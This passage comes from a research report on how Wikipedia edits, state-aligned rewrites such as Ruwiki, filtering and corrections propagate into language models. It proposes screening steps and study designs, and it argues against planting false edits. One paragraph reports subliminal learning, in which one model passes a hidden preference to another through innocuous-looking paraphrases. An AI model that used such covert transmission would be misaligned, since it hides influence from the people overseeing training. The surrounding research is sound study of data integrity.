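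A filter may impose its owner's view, and Ruwiki shows that this can be done by changing a small share of articles. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, founded it in 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared over 1.9 million of its articles with the Russian Wikipedia originals and found that 97% were unchanged copies and fewer than 1% were unavailable. Ruwiki's editors had altered only 1.75%, but those articles attracted 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. About 44% of the changes in content concerned which country a territory belongs to, international sanctions, or terms for the invasion of Ukraine.

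A random sample of Ruwiki would therefore show almost nothing wrong with it. Its founder has announced plans to train language models on it, and it could also reach other developers by accident. If a crawler visited a Ruwiki page after the Wikipedia original, software that keeps the newer of two near-duplicates might keep the altered copy.

TildeOpen differs from Ruwiki in important ways, because its developers removed text instead of rewriting it and explained what they had done. But both projects took some of their rules from the law where they operate and concentrated on a small share of the text with great political weight. A developer in any country could give similar reasons for a filter, so good intentions and a small percentage of affected text are not enough to justify one.

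Developers could sensibly leave disputes about content to Wikipedia's editors wherever an edition has enough independent editors to settle them. Developers would handle stale and altered copies elsewhere on the web, text that remains from networks Wikipedia has already banned, and editions where outside evidence points to capture, since editors can't deal with these. They should publish their rules for each case and report new suspicions to Wikipedia, because a correction there will reach every developer who uses the next snapshot.

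### Logging changes claim by claim

Plain text comparisons are a poor basis for any of these decisions because they show only changes in wording, so the reader must work out which facts changed. Martin and Van Durme propose a claim-level log called a Knowledge Pull Request, after the "pull requests" programmers use to propose changes to software. A language model splits an article and a set of sources into single claims, then labels each source claim as already covered by the article, in conflict with it, or absent from it. A reviewer sees the labeled claims next to the proposed changes to the text.

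A developer could use the same method to compare an old version of an article with a new one. The comparison has to run in both directions. A search for claims that the old version lacks will find additions, but the paid edits described earlier often worked by deletion, and those appear only when the software looks for old claims that are missing from the new version. For Varnestad, the log might look like this:

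| Claim | Old version | New version | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1974 | 1947 | Conflict |
| An inquiry blamed her firm for the cracked bridge | Yes | No | Removed |
| She won a national engineering prize | No | Yes | Added |
| She designed the bridge | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

The first row looks like a correction. The next two may each be defensible, but together they make the article more favourable to the firm, and a reviewer can see that quickly.

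Martin and Van Durme tested the method on a different task, adding facts from other language editions to English articles. The rewritten articles included 89% of the new claims, compared with 72% when the model worked directly from the source text. The changes also formed 11 separate blocks for a reviewer to approve instead of 15. These results show that the logs organise information well, but the test did not measure whether a log helps anyone detect steering, and no human reviewers took part. The method also takes a fair amount of computation, since every step needs a language model.

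One of the software's default settings would be harmful here. With no reviewer to settle conflicts, the software withheld every conflicting claim, because deciding which source to trust is an unsolved problem. A correction nearly always conflicts with the text it corrects, so this default would block the change from 1974 to 1947 and keep the error.

### A screening procedure

A developer could combine these methods in the following order:

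1. **Start from the page history.** Plain text has lost the dates and accounts that most of the later steps need. Hold back very recent edits, and use revert risk only to find probable vandalism.
2. **Log the changed claims in both directions.** List additions, removals and conflicts. Separate corrections from updates, where the world itself has changed, because an update doesn't make the old statement an error.
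3. **Check whether each disputed claim is supported.** Open the cited sources, put them in order of date, and look for one that does not depend on Wikipedia. Do this before looking at who made the edit, so that a suspicious account does not count against a true statement.
4. **Check separately whether the editing was organised.** Look across articles for linked accounts, bursts of activity and the same kind of source replacing another. Begin with networks that Wikipedia has already identified, where flags are more likely to be right.
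5. **Where a claim is supported and the editing was organised, look at the balance.** Compare the group's additions and removals with what independent accounts of the subject include. An open, even-handed project should pass.
6. **Choose the response that removes the least.** Replace an unsupported claim with the last supported version. Describe both sides of an honest dispute. If a campaign has deleted accurate criticism, put the criticism back and keep the accurate praise.
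7. **Require a human decision before removing anything for its slant.** The reviewers should include people who read the language and who disagree about the politics. Record the reason for each decision.
8. **Measure the errors.** Have other reviewers check random samples of the accepted and rejected changes without knowing the first decision. Report the results by language, subject and type of editor, since a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group.
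9. **Publish the rules and the log, and accept appeals.** Send probable steering to Wikipedia's editors with the evidence. If they reject the suspicion, reconsider the filter before the next training run.

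## Measuring propagation from one model generation to the next

The effect of filtering out an edit or letting it through appears only in the answers of later models. The simplest way to look for it is to ask an old model and a new one the same question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes three years of doing this with questions about USTC Hackergame, a Chinese student hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answers correctly treated the contest as real but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from 2023.

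The answers show that information about the contest reached later models, but not how. The two models came from different companies, and the newer one may have given better answers on almost every topic. To link a new answer to a change on Wikipedia, researchers need many changes with known dates and a control group to estimate how much the answers would have improved anyway.

### Choosing the changes and the controls

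Suppose a developer has two models of similar size. The older model's training data ends in June 2025 and the newer one's in June 2026. Researchers testing both in December 2026 could collect two groups of facts from Wikipedia's page histories:

| Group | When editors made the change | Could the older model have learned it? | Could the newer model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | October 2025 to January 2026 | No | Yes |
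| Controls | September to November 2026 | No | No |

Editors eventually changed the facts in both groups, so the groups differ mainly in when that happened. The gaps of a few months around each cutoff matter because a model's knowledge can extend past the date its developer reports.

The two groups should also be similar in the type of fact, the number of readers, how long the old version had been up and how many other sources cover the subject. They will unavoidably differ in that the control errors were still on Wikipedia when the newer model's data ended, so that model had extra chances to learn them. This could lower the controls' scores and make the effect of the changes look too large.

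A third group, made up of facts that never changed, helps to check for this. If the newer model improves much more on those facts than on the controls, the lingering errors may be the reason. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a starting point because it divides the facts in Wikipedia snapshots from 2014 to 2024 into changed and unchanged ones.

Comparing models of similar size matters because larger models store more facts. Li asked 201 models up to 1,400 questions of varying obscurity. Among 93 open models, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Developers of closed models seldom disclose size, so the controls have to account for any difference in size.

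Corrections, removed hoaxes and contested rewordings need separate results, because a "new answer" means something different for each:

| Kind of change | Example | What counts as the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Odile Varnestad's birth year changes from 1974 to 1947 | 1947 |
| Removed hoax | Editors delete an article about an invented war | The model does not describe the war as real |
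| Contested rewording | A birthplace changes from Estonia to the Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic | The model uses the new label |

If the newer model gave the new answer more often than the older one, that would be an improvement for corrections and hoaxes, but for a contested rewording it would show only that the label had spread. Hoaxes also need an extra control, because a newer model may be more cautious about all unfamiliar names. Researchers can test for this by asking both models about invented wars that have never appeared online.

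How often models repeat a corrected error can vary with the type of correction. Gracia asked models about corrected EU laws. Among answers that matched either the erroneous or the corrected version, 53% gave the erroneous one when the correction changed a rule's scope, compared with 32% for other corrections.

### Asking the questions

Researchers should settle the questions, scoring rules and calculation before they see any answers. Otherwise they could later drop inconvenient questions, perhaps without meaning to. Gracia recorded a digital fingerprint of each plan in the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves the plan existed by the time of the record. For three steps, the record came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the evidence for the order of events is Gracia's own logs.

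All the questions should be closed-book, because different search systems can make similar models look different. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes an audit of how models handle questions about Iran in Persian. When seven models used the same search index, their average scores differed by at most about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3. When the five most capable models each used their own search, the spread was 0.20. The two comparisons cover different sets of models, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference came from search.

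Researchers need to ask about each fact in several ways, including open and yes-or-no questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that after an update, models gave the new answer to an open question but still confirmed the old one when asked about it directly. A model might answer "1947" when asked for Varnestad's birth year, then agree that she was born in 1974. Researchers who asked only the open question would conclude that the correction had fully replaced the error.

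Scorers should count new, old, other and missing answers separately. They should also exclude facts that changed and then changed back during the study period. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* similarly excludes dates that fall between one office-holder's term and the next.

Missing answers matter because newer models do not always answer more readily. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, could state about the same 200 subjects. About 86% of what GPT-5.2 stated was right, the highest precision of the nine. But it stated only 17% of the facts the researchers were looking for, the lowest share among the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Researchers who ended a study with GPT-5.2 might mistake its tendency to state less for lost knowledge.

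Researchers should store every answer in full, along with the exact model version, the settings and the date, because developers withdraw old models and nobody can query them afterward. This is a particular problem for the controls, which researchers can identify only once editors have changed them. Researchers can partly solve it by asking each new model thousands of questions about ordinary Wikipedia facts when it comes out, then waiting to see which ones editors change. Models with open weights avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy.

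### Calculating the effect

The estimate is the rise in new answers for the changed facts minus the rise for the controls:

effect = (newer − older, changed facts) − (newer − older, controls).

Here is an invented result with 200 facts in each group:

| Group | New answers, older model | New answers, newer model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| Controls | 22% | 30% | 8 points |

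The effect is 45 − 8 = 37 percentage points. Without the controls, the researchers would have attributed all 45 points to the changes. The older model already gives some new answers because the right information existed elsewhere before editors corrected Wikipedia.

If the four percentages came from independent samples, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

1.96 × √( the sum of p × (1 − p) ÷ 200 over the four percentages ) ≈ 12 points,

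where p is each percentage written as a fraction. The effect would then probably be between 25 and 49 points.

Both models answer the same questions, so the samples are not independent, which usually makes the margin of error smaller. Suppose 47% of the changed facts switched to the new answer and 2% switched away from it, compared with 12% and 4% of the controls. Calculating the margin from these switches reduces it to about 9 points.

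Related facts, by contrast, widen the margin of error. If one group of editors relabelled 200 birthplaces, those edits are closer to one independent change than to 200. Suppose the changed facts come from 40 editing projects with five facts each, and the results within a project have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 facts then carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the 12-point margin grows to about 17. Gracia's results show the same problem on a small scale. Treating all the answers as independent gave a range of 36% to 54% for the share of errors, but accounting for five models having answered the same questions widened it to 31% to 60%.

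Asking about each fact in ten wordings makes the measurement of that fact more reliable but does not increase the number of facts tested. Testing many facts on one pair of models also does not show what would happen with another pair, so the study should be repeated with several developers' models.

### Other explanations for a new answer

#### The world changed too

When an office-holder dies, editors update Wikipedia and newspapers report the death, so a newer model could learn about it from either source. The controls do not help separate the two sources, because both the Wikipedia edits and the news about them came too late for both models.

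The most informative changes are therefore ones that happened only on Wikipedia, such as the correction of Varnestad's birth year. A 1998 newspaper interview had already given the correct year, 1947. If nobody else published anything new about her during the study period, the new text came from Wikipedia and from sites or datasets that copied or rewrote it. An increase larger than that of the controls would then be good evidence of propagation.

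Researchers can check for other new text by searching web archives and news databases, and drop any fact that received new coverage. But the remaining facts will mostly be obscure. Many models will have learned neither the old version nor the new one, so the study will need more facts to detect an effect.

Researchers who keep only facts for which the older model gave the old answer must apply the same rule to the controls. Some of the older model's answers were lucky guesses, and a second model would change them by chance.

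#### Later training changed the answer

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more often or choose its answers differently, even if its stored facts stay the same. The controls remove this effect only if it is equally strong in both groups. If developers release the base model (the version before fine-tuning), researchers can repeat the comparison on it. If the increase appears only in the fine-tuned versions, the correction may have come from the fine-tuning examples.

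Researchers also need to know whether the newer model started from the older one's weights, because inherited weights can make a correction harder to learn. For closed models, Li proposes looking for clues in how often two models give the same wrong answer about rare facts. In Li's tests, this helped distinguish models that shared weights from models trained separately.

#### The newer model learned from an older one

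Developers often train new models on text that older models generated. If an older model wrote that Varnestad was born in 1974, a newer one could learn the error from that text even if every copy of her Wikipedia article in its training data was correct. The correction would then look less effective than it was.

Researchers can detect this kind of inheritance by looking for made-up answers that both models give. Suppose the older model outputs 1952, a year that never appeared in any version of the article or in any other source, and the newer model does too. Coincidence could explain one such match but is unlikely to explain dozens. Shared weights would produce the same pattern, so researchers have to rule those out first. If the developer has published the generated text, researchers can also search it for the old claim.

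Some traits can pass from one model to another that trains on its text, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. This is called subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase other text. Training on the paraphrases raised a second model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. Neither strict filtering for faithful paraphrases nor using text that contradicted the preference prevented this.

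It is unclear how common subliminal learning is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced it for animal preferences but found that it varied between traits, tasks and models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it did not appear when the two models came from different base models. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs. It also describes an experiment in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training.

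These experiments concern preferences, such as a liking for owls, which are quite different from facts such as a birth year. They are more relevant to slanted text, since a model could in principle pass on a favourable attitude to a government through text about something else. Individual facts seem much more likely to be passed on through generated text that openly states the old answer.

#### Old copies remained

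A correction may have little effect on the newer model because it was missing from the training data, because older copies of the article outnumbered it, or because the model trained on it but didn't retain it. It could be missing if the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was earlier than the correction. If the training data is open, researchers can tell these explanations apart by counting the copies of each version. With closed models, they can estimate the effective cutoff and repeat the questions on the next generation. They should not adjust their estimate of the correction's effect to remove the influence of old copies, because that influence is part of what happens to corrections in practice.

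### Training twin models

The strongest test is to train two models identically except for one passage in their training data, so that any difference between them must come from that passage. Speck and Shepard (2026) did this in *Learned, Then Lost* with GPT-2, a small, older design with 124 million parameters. They trained 32 models on 2.5 billion tokens, with four conditions for each of eight random seeds.

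The four models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 of 9,536 training steps. At step 200, three of them each received a replacement text containing a different 194-token passage. One passage described Jimmie Nicol, who briefly played drums for the Beatles, another described an invented session pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and the third was random characters. The fourth model received the original text. After that, all four trained on the same data again.

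Fifty steps later, models trained on either the Nicol or the Harrington passage had about 4% lower perplexity on that passage than models trained on the other one. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect a difference for either passage. The test could rule out a lasting 4% advantage for the Harrington passage with reasonable confidence. For the Nicol passage, it could reliably detect only differences of about 8% or more, so a 4% advantage might have gone undetected.

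This fits the earlier finding that models forget facts they rarely encounter, but it is close to a worst case because each passage appeared only once, very early in the training of a small model. A Wikipedia correction may appear several times and close to the end of training.

Replacing any training text caused a model to drift slightly, and this drift alone changed how well it predicted passages it had never seen. A twin test of a Wikipedia correction should therefore give one model the old wording and the other the new wording in the same place. Comparing a model that saw the correction with one that saw unrelated text would mix the correction's effect with the drift.

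#### What twins cost

Each run took 9.8 hours, so the 32 runs took about 315 hours of machine time. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 90,000 times as much computation per run. Training such a model twice to test one birth year would be very hard to justify.

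Researchers can reduce the cost by testing many facts at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They compared it with OLMo 2 1B, an existing model trained without the alterations. The experiments altered 1.8% of the training data and had little effect on the model's general performance. Five of them repeated earlier studies and produced similar results.

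The same approach would suit Wikipedia corrections. Researchers could randomly split 400 corrected facts into two halves. Model A would train on the new versions of the first half and the old versions of the second, and model B would do the reverse. Researchers could then compare the two models on each fact, so two training runs would test all 400. If one model happened to be better overall, its advantage would largely cancel out.

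The facts must not affect one another, so two corrections to the same biography should go in the same half. Bordt and Pawelczyk also devised a way to check for interference between experiments before the main run, using short additional training runs on an existing model. They found very little interference in their own setup.

In another of their experiments, software measured how well the model had learned a set of invented facts every 1,000 training steps, then raised or lowered the number of texts about them. By the end, the model answered 25% of the related questions correctly. Researchers could use the same method with real corrections to find out how many copies of the corrected text it takes to overcome a given number of copies of the old one.

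Models trained only on text from before a set date are an easier compromise, because some already exist. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Researchers can be more confident that an older model in such a series never trained on a later correction. But the models in a series differ by a year or more of text on all subjects, so the study would still need controls.

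### Why researchers should not plant false edits

Planting false statements on Wikipedia and waiting for them to appear in models would be wrong, even though it would produce clear evidence. It would deceive readers who never agreed to take part, waste volunteers' time and possibly harm the people the articles describe. Wikipedia's policies forbid research that damages articles, even temporarily.

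The researchers could not undo the harm either, because restoring the page would not correct the snapshots, mirrors and training sets that had already copied the false claim, and circular citation could bring the claim back.

Genuine corrections offer a better experiment. Suppose researchers have found 400 minor errors and have a reliable source for each correction. They could randomly choose 200 to correct now and leave the rest until after the next model's training cutoff. The delayed 200 would be a randomized control group. The researchers should agree the plan with Wikipedia's editors first, and should correct anything about health or living people at once. They should also let other editors fix any of the delayed errors in the meantime.

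### The state media study on newer models

The closest real example of a comparison across generations comes from Waight and colleagues, who reran parts of the state media study published in Nature on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers have since released newer models. Waight and Yang report in *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that the findings held steady.

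The newer models completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media much more often than the older ones did. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. Across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, the correlation was −0.89. That is very strong, but it measures how closely the countries follow a line, not how steep the line is, so it doesn't show whether the slant grew.

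Several parts of the method changed along with the models:

| | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested on phrases | 5, from two companies | 10, from six companies |
| Longest completion allowed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Where a match could appear | Start of the completion | Anywhere in the completion |
| Instructions for completing phrases | Continue the sentence | Continue directly, without comments |
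| Judges for the country comparison | GPT-4o and Claude Opus | Six models for most comparisons, one for two newer models |
| Refusals in the country comparison | Judged like other answers | Left out |

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's website, explains the changes to the phrase test. Newer models often add comments before they continue a phrase, so the researchers began to accept a match anywhere in the completion. Because they had stored the older models' completions in full, they could rescore them under the new rule. But those completions were limited to 64 tokens, and a longer completion has more places for a match, which may account for some of the increase.

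Newer models also completed more of the ordinary Chinese web phrases that serve as the test's control, as expected of larger models. The design described above would therefore subtract the rise for ordinary phrases from the rise for state media phrases. Only the remainder would suggest that state media had become more prominent in the models, though it could also come from a change in which web pages developers used.

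Refusals also make models harder to compare. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the country comparison, and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Leaving refusals out means the two models' results cover different questions. If DeepSeek refused the most sensitive ones, its remaining answers might look more or less slanted than a full set would.

The gap between languages can also hide a slant. A model that praises the Chinese government equally in Chinese and English has no gap at all. *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing different models' answers to the same question in the same language, and combining those results with the comparisons between languages. It gives each pairing of a model and a language a score, s, so that

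probability that A's answer is judged more favourable than B's = s(A) ÷ ( s(A) + s(B) ).

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as most favourable to China in both languages. The scores are relative to the models in the test, so adding or removing a model can change them. Comparing generations would require ranking the old and new models together.

Repeating the study makes it much less likely that the original findings applied only to older models. It doesn't measure propagation in the sense used here, because the researchers did not trace a dated change in the text through to the models' answers, and state media text was available before both generations of models.

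### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders could carry out most of this design if developers published the following for each model:

1. The date and language of each Wikipedia snapshot, and how many times the model trained on it.
2. The dates of the web crawls, and the rule for choosing between near-identical pages.
3. Whether the model started from an earlier model's weights.
4. Which models generated any synthetic text, and from what sources.
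5. What later training changed, including when the model should decline to answer.
6. Continued access to older versions with search switched off.

A developer could also let researchers search the training data without releasing it. Liu and colleagues say their tool for matching answers to training text works for any model whose provider has the full data. A more limited service could report how many documents contain "Varnestad (born 1974)" and how many "Varnestad (born 1947)". These counts would show whether the correction was in the training data, though not what caused an answer.

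Current law requires much less. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to do so. The official template covers the latest date of data collection, the names of large public datasets, the main websites crawled and some information about synthetic data. A Wikipedia snapshot that makes up a fraction of a percent of the text may not appear by name. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a general description of the datasets, including their sources, the period of collection and any use of synthetic data.

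These summaries can help researchers choose safe dates for their controls. Neither law requires a developer to give the date of each Wikipedia snapshot, say how often the model trained on it, explain which duplicates it kept, or keep old models available for testing.
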